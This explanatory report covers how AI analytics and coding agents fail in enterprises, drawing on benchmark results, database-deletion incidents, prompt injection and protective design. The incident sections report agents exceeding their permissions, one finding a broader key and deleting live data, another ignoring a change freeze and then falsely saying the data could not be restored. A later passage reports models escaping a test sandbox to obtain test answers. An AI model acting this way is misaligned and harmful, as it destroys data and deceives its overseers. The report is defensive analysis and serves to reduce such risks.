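Researchers at the online marketplace Thumbtack looked for such errors in an internal analytics agent (*Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 50 questions, ten from each of five business areas, and tested two model configurations, called Fast and Reasoning, with the same tools and instructions. Each configuration answered every question three times, in random order and in separate sessions, producing 300 traces.

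For the ten finance questions, experts also wrote detailed reference answers that specify the table the agent should use, the intermediate calculations it should make, and the expected numbers.

| Result | Fast | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Answers using real data | 21% | 73% |
| Early refusals | 73% | 0% |
| Runs that hit the limit on tool use | 0% | 16% |
| Runs with implausible numbers | 2% | 11% |
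| Runs where the answer contradicts the agent's own query | 5% | 7% |
| Questions where the tables or interpretation changed between runs | 21 of 50 | 41 of 50 |
| Required table used (finance) | 0% | 50% |
| Required breakdown made (finance) | 3% | 10% |

Reasoning, the stronger configuration, was clearly more useful than Fast, but it also gave more wrong answers that a reader might believe, partly because it answered more often. It used real data in about 110 runs, compared with about 32 for Fast. If all the contradictions occurred in those runs, they fell from about a quarter of answers with Fast to a tenth with Reasoning. Implausible numbers became more common even per answer.

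Fast is also a weak baseline because its runs failed the study's own validity check for refusals, missing data and technical faults such as failed logins. Kolli and colleagues say that a batch that fails this check should not be scored for quality. The results for Reasoning, which passed, are therefore more informative than the difference between Reasoning and Fast.

Across three attempts at each of 50 questions, Reasoning changed its tables or its interpretation of the query on 41. On eight others it kept the same interpretation but reported different values, and its results were stable on only one. Some of the changes may be harmless, since two tables can hold the same sales. But changing tables can also change what "revenue" means, and a manager who sees only one coherent answer can't tell that the agent might have used a different definition the next day. More attempts per question would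 probably have revealed more inconsistency.

### A nearly exact figure from the wrong table

One finance question required comparing first-quarter revenue with the same quarter a year earlier. In one run, Reasoning found a plausible revenue table and reported totals within about 0.3% of the reference answer, and its monthly trends were also close. But the table was not the one the expert had prescribed. The agent also left out a required breakdown of revenue into the number of projects and the revenue per project, along with checks on what had driven the change.

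Whether this answer was correct depends on what the manager wants to know. It was good enough for most meetings as a total revenue figure, but it might be less adequate for measuring growth. If true growth was 2% and each year's total was off by up to 0.3%, the reported growth could be anywhere from 1.4% to 2.6%, though it would stay close to 2% if both errors went in the same direction.

The answer did little to explain the change. Suppose a marketplace had 100,000 projects last year at €100 each, and its revenue has since risen from €10 million to €11 million. It might now have 110,000 projects at €100 each, which would mean it is growing, or 88,000 at €125, which would mean it is losing business while charging more. A manager who sees only total revenue can't tell which happened.

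Using the wrong table matters even though the totals nearly matched. The 0.3% gap suggests that the two tables treat something differently, perhaps refunds or cancelled projects, and the gap could be much larger next quarter. A large mistake can also produce a small gap. The agents in Ye's fee example left out a whole class of rules but were only about 0.2% off.

In fairness to the agent, the manager asked only for a comparison, and the agent had no shared glossary identifying the official table. The total was right, but only because two tables happened to agree, so the company couldn't rely on the answer or safely repeat the analysis.

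The same faults were common in the other finance runs. All 30 Reasoning runs produced a complete, plausible answer, but 15 used a table other than the official one and 27 left out the required breakdown. Grading only the final answers would have hidden both problems. But the study covers ten finance questions at one company, and the researchers didn't measure how often two experts would agree on a reference answer. Each reference answer took a few hours to write and review, which may explain why few companies have such tests.

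### What tests on company databases measure

Many benchmarks in this field test text-to-SQL, the translation of an ordinary question into a database query. They usually run the model's query and compare the result with a reference. *EntSQL* (2026), which uses operational data and private business rules from a real company, requires the results to match but ignores their order. Thumbtack's revenue answer would fail such a test. Rumiantsau and Fokeev ignore differences below 1%, so the revenue answer and the fee that left out a class of rules would probably both pass under their rule. *GROUND* (2026) criticises older benchmarks because approved metrics, required filters and access rules are not a main part of their tests.

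Models still score low on real company databases. *BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024, since revised) tests them on three private data warehouses, the large databases in which companies collect records for analysis. The researchers took queries from the companies' logs and generated more from the same patterns, for a total of 9,128. The databases average about 100 tables and 870 columns, often with cryptic names and no stated links between tables. To list the rooms in "Stata building", for example, a model has to find the building's code, 32, in a separate table.

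The best methods using GPT-5.2 answered 10.8% of the BEAVER questions correctly. When the researchers supplied the right tables, columns, links, codes and a plan for splitting up the query, accuracy rose to 30.1%. Finding the right data is therefore a large part of the difficulty, but most queries were wrong even with this help. In November 2026, *NIFT-SQL* (2026) still cited 10.8% as the best result. GPT-5.2 is several generations old, so current models would probably do better.

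*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (Ma, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on a different test. The researchers interviewed six companies that were building data agents, then used public datasets to imitate the disorder of company data. For example, the same book might have the code "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in another. The best of three agents, which used models from the first half of 2026, answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly in a single attempt.

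In this test, 90% of the wrong answers came from bad planning or faulty execution, and few came from choosing the wrong data. But at Thumbtack, half of the stronger configuration's finance runs used the wrong table. A likely reason is that most of the test datasets have fewer than ten tables, while a company may have several competing revenue tables. A company can't assume that its agent will make errors at the same stages as agents in a benchmark.

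The 104 questions also exclude open-ended ones such as "why are my sales going down?", and so questions like the revenue one, because they have no single stable answer that software can check. Even when a question has a single answer, the reference answer may be wrong. Ma, Shankar and colleagues cite an audit that found annotation errors in 52.8% of the questions in one older text-to-SQL test and 62.8% in another.

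A study from Oracle shows that high benchmark scores may not carry over to a company's own questions. In *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a text-to-SQL system to a real internal customer's requirements. One system, built by Grok 4.7, answered 76% of the questions on the public Spider benchmark correctly, above the target of 60%. But the customer's database rejected 13 of its 100 queries for real production questions, more than the ten allowed. Another system also passed the Spider target, but 23 of its production queries failed.

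The production test caught only visible failures like these. It checked whether the SQL was valid, so a valid query on the wrong table would have passed. The study's production figures therefore don't measure how often such silent errors occurred.

In a simulated company, the correct answers are known because the designers decide what is true. *Argo-Bench* (2026) spreads the evidence across a simulated data warehouse of 7.49 billion rows and grades agents on the consequences of the actions they choose. AvalancheBench, another simulation, tests how an error in one answer affects other answers.

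### How one wrong result spoils others

*AvalancheBench* (Kłeczek, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents with 58 questions about three invented businesses: a clothing brand, a travel agency and a software company. An agent receives all the questions about a business at once, decides which results to compute first and which to reuse, and writes a report. Much of the evidence is in customer reviews, advertising images and scanned documents, so the agent needs to interpret text and pictures as well as query tables.

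Kłeczek and colleagues tested five combinations of model and harness, each three times. The best, GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness called CoCo, averaged 0.82 out of 1 across the three businesses. The travel agency was the hardest for every combination, with scores from 0.42 to 0.70.

The researchers then traced 252 failed answers from four of the five combinations to their earliest cause. Misread requirements accounted for 51.5% of the lost points. For example, in one question the agent had to compare sales during the peak months of a product defect. It had correctly identified the peak as June to September in its previous answer, but it compared sales from April to September. It used the right months in its other two runs.

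Another 36.3% of the lost points came from agents misusing or avoiding database functions that use a language model to read text or images. Agents often searched for keywords instead, which missed cases where a support ticket cited a document that had a suitable title but covered a different product.

The travel agency's advertising images show how an error spreads. No table records what each image depicts, yet several questions depend on it. One is whether polished ads get more clicks than natural-looking photos. Polished ads lead by 8.35% overall, but the agency used them more often for popular subjects, and the lead shrinks to 3.88% among images of the same subject.

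The first travel question asks the agent to group the images by subject. There are six groups, and a top grade requires at least five. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 in the Claude Code harness did the following.

1. It described a single image and wrote a list of twelve general labels.
2. It sorted all the images into those labels and found at most four of the six groups.
3. It used the incomplete groups to work out which visitors were interested in which subjects.
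4. It used those visitor groups to recommend budgets and advertising strategies.

The agent lost points on the first question and four later ones because its grouping was incomplete. The later answers could be sensible given those groups and still miss whole audiences.

Root errors and the later failures they caused accounted for 42.2% of the points lost across all the failures the researchers traced. About 34 root errors led to about 66 further failures, or roughly two each. Some answers that depended on a wrong result did not fail because they used only the correct part of it. In one run, the agent built new visitor groups for three later questions and earned full marks on all three.

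Six of the seven researchers work or worked at Snowflake, which makes CoCo, the harness with the highest score. Snowflake also makes the database functions that every agent in the test used. The researchers attribute only 2.5% of the lost points to wrong output from those functions and far more to the agents' use of them. This division may well be right, but outsiders should check it against the public data before a buyer relies on it. The finding about root errors does less to favour or count against any product.

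Three language models graded the reports, and all three agreed on 67% of the grades. The researchers have not yet compared these grades with those of independent human graders. They also kept the tables small and well documented, so the benchmark hardly tests the choice of source, which caused so much trouble at Thumbtack.

### Spreading errors and long chains

People often use "compounding" to mean both the falling chance of success that pⁿ describes and the spread of a root error. The formula doesn't show how many results one mistake will spoil.

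Suppose a report contains ten figures. If the agent calculates each one separately, with an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If all ten instead use one shared table that has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the agent makes no other mistakes, the chance that all ten are right is 95%.

Both versions average 0.5 wrong figures per report. The shared table makes a report with no errors more likely, but when the table is wrong, all ten figures are wrong. Those figures are also consistent with one another, so a reader who compares them finds no contradiction. A single wrong figure in the first version is more likely to contradict the others.

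If separate errors are the main problem, the agent needs fewer steps or greater accuracy at each one. Checking a few shared results may prevent most of the damage when errors in those results are the main problem. Both problems occurred in AvalancheBench, where 57.8% of the lost points came from errors that neither spread nor came from another answer.

### Shared definitions

Companies can reduce the risk of answering the wrong question or using the wrong source by defining their terms in a shared set of definitions called a semantic layer. It might define "revenue" as paid invoices after returns, name the official table and give the formula. It can also document oddities in the data, such as a promotion code of 1 that means "no discount".

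Some semantic layers only give the agent definitions to read before it writes its own query. Others enforce the definitions in software. When the agent requests "revenue by region", a program generates the SQL from the stored formula. If the agent requests a metric that doesn't exist, the program returns an error, which exposes a mistake that might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev of Cube, which sells semantic layers, tested the advisory kind on a sample retail database. They gave three leading models a short document of definitions along with the table structure. Accuracy rose from between 45% and 51% to about 68% for all three models, so almost a third of the answers were still wrong. An analyst who knew the data wrote the document, and many of the questions deliberately depended on its conventions, so the gain may be larger than a typical company would see. Each model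 had one attempt, with no chance to run a query and correct it.

How an agent receives the definitions also matters. Ye tested this with DABstep, a benchmark of questions about payments data. One version of the agent had the company's whole manual in its instructions, and another could look up definitions one at a time. To separate the effect of the definitions from the effect of the tools, Ye also tested the lookup tools with every definition left blank. The table shows the two strongest models' accuracy on 332 hard questions.

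| What the agent had | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Table structure only | 22.9% | 37.0% |
| Full manual in its instructions | 23.8% | 50.3% |
| Lookup tools with blank definitions | 38.0% | 51.2% |
| Lookup tools with real definitions | 68.4% | 77.4% |

The agent that received the manual still got the €50 example wrong, even though the manual contained the rule about empty fields in the fee table. On questions that needed six fee conditions, GPT-5.6 included all six in its query 98% of the time when it could look them up, but 4% of the time when they were in the long manual. A company that has already put its definitions into the agent's instructions may therefore gain a lot by making each one easy to look up. Ye had to reconstruct the benchmark's secret answers, which probably makes the scores a few points too high.

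The definitions helped with questions about fees, which made up nearly all the hard ones. On the few dozen others, they gave no detectable advantage over the manual. They also helped less with questions that needed further reasoning, such as what would happen if a fee changed. GPT-5.6 answered only 56% of these, compared with 95% of the questions that stored formulas could answer directly. The revenue question needs such reasoning after the agent has found the right total.

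Agents also looked up rules and then misapplied them. With a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the version with definitions got 33 questions wrong that a version without the lookup tools got right. In 26 of those cases, it had looked up the relevant subject. A nearly identical run with the same model had almost the same overall accuracy, but the grade changed on 94 of 401 questions. Shared definitions therefore don't guarantee that a manager who asks the same question twice will get the same answer.

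Enforced definitions can prevent the agent from altering a formula. Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite a 2026 test by dbt Labs, another vendor, in which systems with enforced definitions typically failed by refusing to answer, while ordinary text-to-SQL failed by confidently giving wrong numbers. But the agent can still choose the wrong metric, such as revenue before returns when the manager means revenue after returns, and the software will then calculate that metric correctly.

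A semantic layer can contain an error that causes many others. The payments manual didn't explain that some fields use an empty list to mean "applies to everything", so Ye had to infer it from the data. Reversing that interpretation would change the answers to 87 of the 97 questions that depended on the full set of fee conditions. A wrong definition of revenue could similarly make every report in the company wrong, and the reports would still agree with each other. Definitions therefore need an owner and more careful checking than any single report.

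### Required steps, records and extra checks

Giving an agent a definition of revenue doesn't ensure that it breaks revenue down. Kolli and colleagues therefore recommend enforcing important steps as well as describing them. For the revenue question, the harness could reject a final answer until the trace contains a comparison by region, product and customer type. The Thumbtack study didn't test this remedy. Enforcement would probably prevent omissions, but the agent could still use the wrong table for the comparison, or ignore the comparison when explaining the fall in revenue. A fixed list of steps is also of limited use for questions nobody anticipated.

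Provenance records list the source table, filters, calculations and intermediate results behind each number. People can use them to trace a suspicious figure to its origin, and software can use them to check the agent's work during the run. Yan and colleagues built RADAR, a system that records the inputs and results of each operation. If the record shows that a column contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a search for "United States" and shows the agent the two values. If the record covers only part of the column, RADAR lets the query run, because "United States" might appear in the rest.

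Over 1,054 tasks, RADAR produced 289 silent errors, about 28% of the answers it delivered, compared with 405 for DS-STAR using the same model. Errors in combining and reshaping data fell from 12.4% of delivered answers to 3.7%, but errors in choosing the scope or source fell only from 17.6% to 15.6%. A record can show that the agent used the online-sales table, but software can't detect that this was the wrong choice unless someone has specified the right one.

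Provenance also lets analysts find results that many answers share and check them more carefully. In AvalancheBench, correcting a typical root error would have fixed about three answers, while correcting an isolated error would have fixed one. CoCo and the Codex harness both used GPT-5.6 Sol on the travel agency's data. CoCo made more isolated errors than Codex, but it described every image before choosing the groups and never made a root error. It lost 30% of the available points, compared with 41% for Codex.

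This comparison is suggestive, but the two harnesses differed in other ways, and Kłeczek and colleagues didn't test extra checking directly. For the revenue question, the quarterly total and the list of customers would be the results to check early. If a second model does the checking, it should receive the manager's question as well as the first agent's query. Otherwise it may approve a query that correctly answers a different question.

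None of these measures can recover a meaning that the company has never written down. If "last quarter" could mean the calendar or the financial quarter, the agent has to ask. In the Oracle study, Liu and colleagues gave 15 models a vague request from a simulated customer and measured what share of the hidden requirements each model discovered. Claude Opus 5.5 found 82%, but the average was 60%. The weakest models asked for clarification only two to four times, while some of the best asked about five rounds of well-chosen questions.

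Even after customers disclosed requirements in these conversations, the agents left 874 of the 4,122 (21%) out of their final documents. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person review the list of requirements before the work begins. For the revenue question, the list could be three lines stating which revenue, which quarters and which table the agent will use. A manager can correct those lines in a minute, whereas finding the same mistake in a finished report may require redoing the analysis.

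## What turns a wrong step into a business loss

A wrong query or a misread policy does a company little harm until it leads to an action. Engineers define risk as the probability of a failure multiplied by its severity, or how much harm it does. Nuclear engineers assess reactors this way, and Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use the same split in their safety score for agents in *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*.

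If an agent can fail in several ways, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on over a year and costs s₁, s₂ and so on, then:

expected loss = p₁ × s₁ + p₂ × s₂ + …

Expected annual loss can mislead because it can be the same for two agents with very different risks. Suppose one agent handles 100,000 refunds a year and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $20 each. Its roughly 1,000 errors cost about $20,000 a year. A second agent gets every refund right but has a 1% chance each year of deleting the customer database, which would cost $2 million. Its expected loss is also $20,000 a year.

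| | 1,000 wrong refunds | One deleted database |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Loss in a typical year | $18,800 to $21,200 | nothing |
| Loss in a one-in-a-hundred year | about $21,500 | $2 million |
| Chance of losing over $1 million at least once in ten years | practically zero | 9.6% |

A shop with $500,000 in reserve can budget for the refunds, but the deletion would bankrupt it. A one-year trial would probably lead the shop to choose the wrong agent, because the agent that causes the refunds would cost it $20,000, while the agent that could cause the deletion would have a 99% chance of costing it nothing. The shop would need about 300 years of operation without a deletion to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one is no higher than 1%. It can't wait that long, so it has to look at what the agent would be able to destroy.

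The refund figures also assume that the errors are independent. If the agent misreads a new returns rule, it may get every affected refund wrong until someone notices.

### What sets the severity

Four things largely determine how much a given mistake costs.

Permission is what the agent's credentials (the passwords or digital keys it presents to other software) allow it to read, change or delete. An instruction such as "never touch the payments tables" doesn't reduce permission, because the agent can still carry out the forbidden command.

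Reversibility is whether someone can undo an action, at what cost and within what time. A shop can restore a deleted order from a backup in minutes. It can ask for a mistaken refund back, but some customers will refuse. If it reveals one customer's address to another, it cannot undo the disclosure.

The faster an agent works, the more it can do before anyone can react. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer reported in September 2026 that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. The only source is a Reddit post that no longer exists. Speed matters most when the damage takes many actions. A person can also delete a whole database with one command, though they are more likely to hesitate first.

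Time to discovery is the time between a wrong action and someone noticing it. If the misread returns rule produces 50 wrong $20 refunds every hour, day and night, the shop loses $1,000 if a colleague notices after an hour and $720,000 if someone finds the error in the accounts after 30 days. Discovery can take even longer. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, one of which went unnoticed for months.

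A reversible mistake can become permanent before anyone notices it. If deleted data stay recoverable for 48 hours and the agent deletes them at six on a Friday evening, the recovery period ends before staff arrive on Monday morning.

An undiscovered mistake can also grow. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer interviewed by TechTarget, warns that an agent may take further actions based on its first wrong decision. An early error in an analysis spreads to later figures in the same way, but each of an agent's later actions may change something outside the report.

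### Two identical agents

Suppose two shops use the same agent, with the same model, harness and instructions. Each asks it how many test orders remain from last week's software trial. In both shops, the agent also tries to delete the test orders, though nobody asked it to. It omits the filter that would select them, so it sends the live database a command to delete every order.

In the first shop, the agent has read-only access. The database rejects the command and returns an error, and an employee spends ten minutes finding out why. In the second shop, the agent has administrator credentials, so the database deletes 400,000 orders and reports success.

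The agents made the same error with the same probability, and they would score the same if tested alone. The error was more severe in one shop only because the two shops set up access differently. The refusal in the first shop also produced an error message that exposed the mistake, while the second shop may discover it only when customers complain.

Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* describes a real case much like the second shop's. A coding agent wiped a live database after reading the database's address from a settings file in its working folder. The agent had not been searching for live credentials. Without that file, the same command would have reached a database on the developer's machine and done no damage.

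Denying an agent access protects the company only if the agent can't find a stronger credential elsewhere. In the PocketOS incident below, the agent ran into an access problem, searched for another key and found one.

### Whether read-only access makes an agent safe

Read-only access protects the database, but a company can still lose money by acting on what the agent reports. Suppose the shop's analytics agent forecasts Christmas demand for kettles. It counts an order twice if it was sent in two parcels, and predicts sales of 30,000 when the right figure is 20,000. The purchasing manager buys 30,000 kettles at $15 each. In January the shop sells the 10,000 left over for $6 each and loses $90,000.

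The agent changed no records and had no permission to buy anything, but the manager did, and relied on its forecast. The shop could have cancelled the order until the supplier shipped it, so the mistake was at first easier to reverse than a deletion, but it was much harder to discover. A deleted database stops the business within minutes, whereas a bad forecast causes no visible problem until the kettles fail to sell. Restoring a backup would not help either, because the data were never damaged.

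Reading data can do harm directly if the agent also messages people. A customer service agent that can look up any customer's file can show it to the wrong customer, and the company cannot take the information back.

Still, read-only access is useful. The agent cannot corrupt the records that everyone else depends on, and a person has to act on a wrong analysis before it causes a loss. In the kettle case, the company had weeks in which someone could have compared the forecast with last year's sales, but that time only helps if someone uses it to check.

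### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr, spent nine days building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent then deleted a live database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. SaaStr published its own account, and Fortune (2025) interviewed Lemkin.

1. Replit used a single database for testing and live use, which Lemkin had not realised. With two databases, the agent's mistake would have damaged only test data.
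2. Lemkin declared a freeze on all changes and repeated it in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text. Had Replit's software enforced it by withdrawing the agent's permission to write, the chain would have ended here.
3. The agent received empty results from some queries and ran destructive commands on the live data. A delay before deletion would have left time to cancel them.
4. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked.

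If Lemkin had believed the last message, a recoverable deletion might have become permanent. An agent that has just made a serious mistake is not a reliable judge of whether it can be repaired. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a statement next time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database while working in development, and wrote that this "should never be possible". The accounts of the eleven warnings in capitals and the false statement about recovery come only from Lemkin and SaaStr. The often-repeated detail that the agent "panicked" comes from the agent itself. When someone asks a model why it did something, it writes a new explanation that fits the conversation but may not describe what caused the action, so the trace is better evidence.

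### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database, which Railway hosted. The following chain of events comes from the founder's post (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*) and the host's reply (Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*).

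1. The agent was doing a routine task in the test environment when a credential didn't match. It could have stopped there and asked.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, on the assumption that the deletion would affect only the test environment. Looking up the volume first might have revealed that it held live data.
3. It searched for a key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. A key restricted to the test environment could not have deleted live data.
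4. It sent the deletion command through Railway's API, the channel by which programs give Railway orders. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours before erasing it. The API erased it at once.
5. The backups that PocketOS could see disappeared along with the volume, and the newest copy left was three months old. Railway had further backups at another site, but Crane did not know this.

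The deletion took nine seconds. Crane discovered it quickly enough to alert Railway within ten minutes, but for more than 30 hours he couldn't get an answer on whether Railway could recover the data. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

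Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, contacted Crane and restored the data within 30 minutes. The final loss was therefore a weekend of disruption, rather than the three months of reservations that Crane's first post described. Most of that weekend was spent finding out that a usable copy existed.

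Later retellings disagree on basic facts. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Crane and Railway, the two parties in a position to know, both describe a Railway key. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operates Cursor. Anthropic supplied the model, but Cursor was a separate company, and Leib asked each company for comment.

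Crane and Railway also disagree about whether a key's access could be limited. Crane writes that Railway offered no way to do this. Abdelwahab replies that Railway had keys for a single project or environment, but that its website didn't make the choice obvious. Railway is probably right about its own product, though Crane has a case too. PocketOS wanted a key that could only change domains, and apart from logins for outside apps, Abdelwahab lists no such key.

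Both parties confirm the type of key, the immediate deletion and the recovery. The details of the original task, the unrelated file and the effect on rental firms come only from Crane's account.

### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

In July 2026 a developer let Claude Opus 5 repair the database behind a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account. The agent had direct access to the live database and could run commands without asking. It used Prisma, a program that manages database structure, to compare two versions of the structure.

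To make the comparison, Prisma needs a disposable "shadow" database in which it can rebuild the structure from scratch. According to Prisma, the program wipes this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's address, so Prisma reset all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 descriptions of software tools. Two tables vanished altogether because the outdated files Prisma rebuilt from didn't include them.

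The command's name, "migrate diff", suggests that it only compares things. A filter that blocked commands containing words like "delete" would have let it through, and a person approving commands one by one might have too. Giving the agent a read-only login to the live database could have stopped the chain, as could a check in Prisma that prevented it from treating a live database as disposable. Prisma's documentation can only warn users not to enter the same address twice.

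The agent reported its own mistake within minutes, but this helped only a little because the backups covered only part of the data and the developer had to rebuild the rest from other sources.

Prisma's explanation makes the story technically plausible, but all the accounts go back to one Reddit post, including the entry in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI.

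### The deleted television season, October 2026

On 14 October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* a month before its premiere. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarises the report, in which unnamed sources said that the production company had given the agent access to the server with the edited episodes. They said the agent then permanently erased the whole project, which had taken hundreds of days' work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a technical breakdown. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) treated the AI claim as disputed from the first day.

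TV4 then investigated and found that human error had caused the deletion, that a backup had failed and that no AI was involved, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*. The raw footage survived, so the producers can edit the season again, but the premiere has moved to 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* includes TV4's denial in its text, but its headline still blames an agent.

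Neither version has independent support. One comes from unnamed sources and the other from TV4's account of its own investigation. TV4's version is better supported because it comes from a named official and follows an inquiry, and without further evidence the case shouldn't count as a failure of an AI agent. The case does show that the cause of a deletion may matter little to the damage it does, since in either version a working backup would have let TV4 keep its November premiere.

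Cases like these make incident totals unreliable, especially those from companies that sell protection against such incidents. A single Reddit post can lead to news articles, a database entry and a vendor's blog post. A count made in mid-October would have included the Swedish season. The totals also omit companies that restored their data and told nobody. Researchers can use them to find first-hand accounts, but not to estimate how often agents destroy data.

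### Instructions hidden in a document

None of these four cases involved an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues focus their submission on such unprovoked failures because they expected most other contributors to write about attacks. But an attacker can also cause the first wrong step.

The model receives the company's rules, the customer's message and the tools' results as one text, and it cannot reliably tell which parts carry authority. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent, for example through an email, a product review or a web page, can include something that looks like an instruction, and the model may follow it. Security specialists call this prompt injection. A supplier's invoice might contain an instruction for any AI reading it to send the customer list to an outside address, written in tiny white letters that an employee wouldn't notice.

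The danger comes from combining access to sensitive systems with exposure to text from outsiders. If an agent reads email from strangers but cannot access anything sensitive, an attacker gains little more than a strange reply. If it can search the customer database but reads only what the company's own staff have written, outsiders have no easy way to influence it. An agent that does both lets a stranger use its credentials, and if it can also send messages or payments, the stranger can have data or money sent to them.

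Ordinary failure rates are a poor guide to the risk from planted instructions, because an attacker chooses the mistake and can keep trying. If a planted instruction works once in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 emails has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Voting among copies of the model is weak protection because every copy reads the same planted text.

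A company can reduce the danger by dividing the work between two agents. One reads the customer's email and may return only an order number and one of ten complaint types. The other holds the payment tool and never sees the email. An attacker can still supply somebody else's order number, so the payment tool has to check that the order belongs to the sender. This design suits refunds better than open-ended research, where the agent needs the full text of the documents it finds.

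### Models as possible insider risks

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said companies should treat an advanced model much like an employee with wide access, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control, according to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in a task.

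With this approach, a company doesn't have to decide whether its model is trustworthy. Banks limit how much a single clerk can transfer even when they don't suspect the clerk of theft, and the same limit protects against carelessness, fraud and blackmail. A limit on an agent likewise works whether the first wrong step was a misreading, as at PocketOS, or a planted instruction. The incidents that TechTarget describes add to the case for such limits. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test system and into servers at another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to a test.

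Two differences between agents and employees suggest that a company should restrict agents more tightly than staff in the same job. Fear of dismissal or prosecution may discourage an employee from deleting a database, but it does not deter an agent in the same way. Employees also differ from one another, while a thousand copies of one agent may all be fooled by the same deceptive sentence. PocketOS accidentally did the reverse, since its agent could use a key to the whole account while doing a routine task.

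### Limits on damage

**Narrow credentials** keep most mistakes small. A company can restrict a credential to certain data or actions, the test environment, a maximum amount, or a few hours. If the payment tool accepts no more than $5,000 in refunds a day, the misread returns rule costs the shop at most $150,000 in 30 days instead of $720,000.

The software that receives the agent's commands has to enforce such limits. Cursor's instructions already told the agent not to run destructive commands unless the user asked, and Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing". Narrow keys are less convenient because the agent fails whenever a task needs slightly more access, and somebody then has to resist issuing a wider key. Railway now offers agents a connection with short-lived keys, a fixed list of tools and access only to projects the user selects. An agent can still use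 an approved tool on the wrong target, so Abdelwahab's claim that these limits mean it can't "go rogue" is too strong.

**Separate test systems** let an agent make its mistakes on data that nobody needs. After the SaaStr incident, Replit began giving each application separate databases for development and live use, and restricted the agent to the development database by default. The credentials must be separate too. PocketOS had a test environment, and Wisp's developer had a separate copy of the code, but both agents could access a key to the live system.

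**Delayed deletion** makes a delete command reversible for a while. In Railway's design, which Abdelwahab had described before the PocketOS incident, the software marks a volume for deletion and erases the data only on a calculated date. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to its API and to the backups. The delay protects data reliably only if it applies to every route by which a command can arrive and the agent cannot shorten it. Without an alert, the delay may run out before anyone notices the deletion. Delayed deletion doesn't help with a wrong payment, a leaked file or a figure that the agent has overwritten. For actions that no delay can cover, a company can require a person's approval beforehand.

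**Independent backups** are the last technical protection, and they failed at least partly in most of these cases. A backup is independent if the credential that can delete the data can't also delete the copy. *Claude Code wiped entire production database* quotes the owner of DataTalksClub, an online course platform, who reported that a single command from an agent deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. An undo function may not restore the data either. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and rollbacks*, a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option, and restoring the live database is a separate procedure.

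Several limits together are much stronger than one, provided that they don't fail for the same reason. If a dangerous command gets past the credentials one time in ten, the delay fails one time in ten and the backup fails one time in twenty, all independently, only one such command in 2,000 permanently destroys data. At PocketOS the failures were not independent. One key gave access to the account, and one API call skipped the delay and removed the visible backups. The agent could reach everything except the copies at another site.

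A company can find such a shared weakness by listing everything the agent could destroy with its own credentials, including copies of the data. It should also practise restoring the data and time how long that takes. Through a practice restore, TV4 would have learned that its backup didn't work, and PocketOS would have learned whom to call.

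## Where people can step in

Narrow credentials and backups limit the damage a wrong step can do. A person can sometimes prevent the wrong step, but only at an oversight point, a place in the run where someone can learn what is happening and change the outcome. Companies decide how many of these points an agent has and where they come. The next section covers whether people at those points notice mistakes.

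### Autonomy, capability and permission

An agent's autonomy is how far it proceeds between oversight points. A company can measure this in steps, minutes or money. A refund agent that waits for approval before each payment may take a dozen steps on its own. If the company only checks the accounts on Fridays, the same agent runs for a week without oversight.

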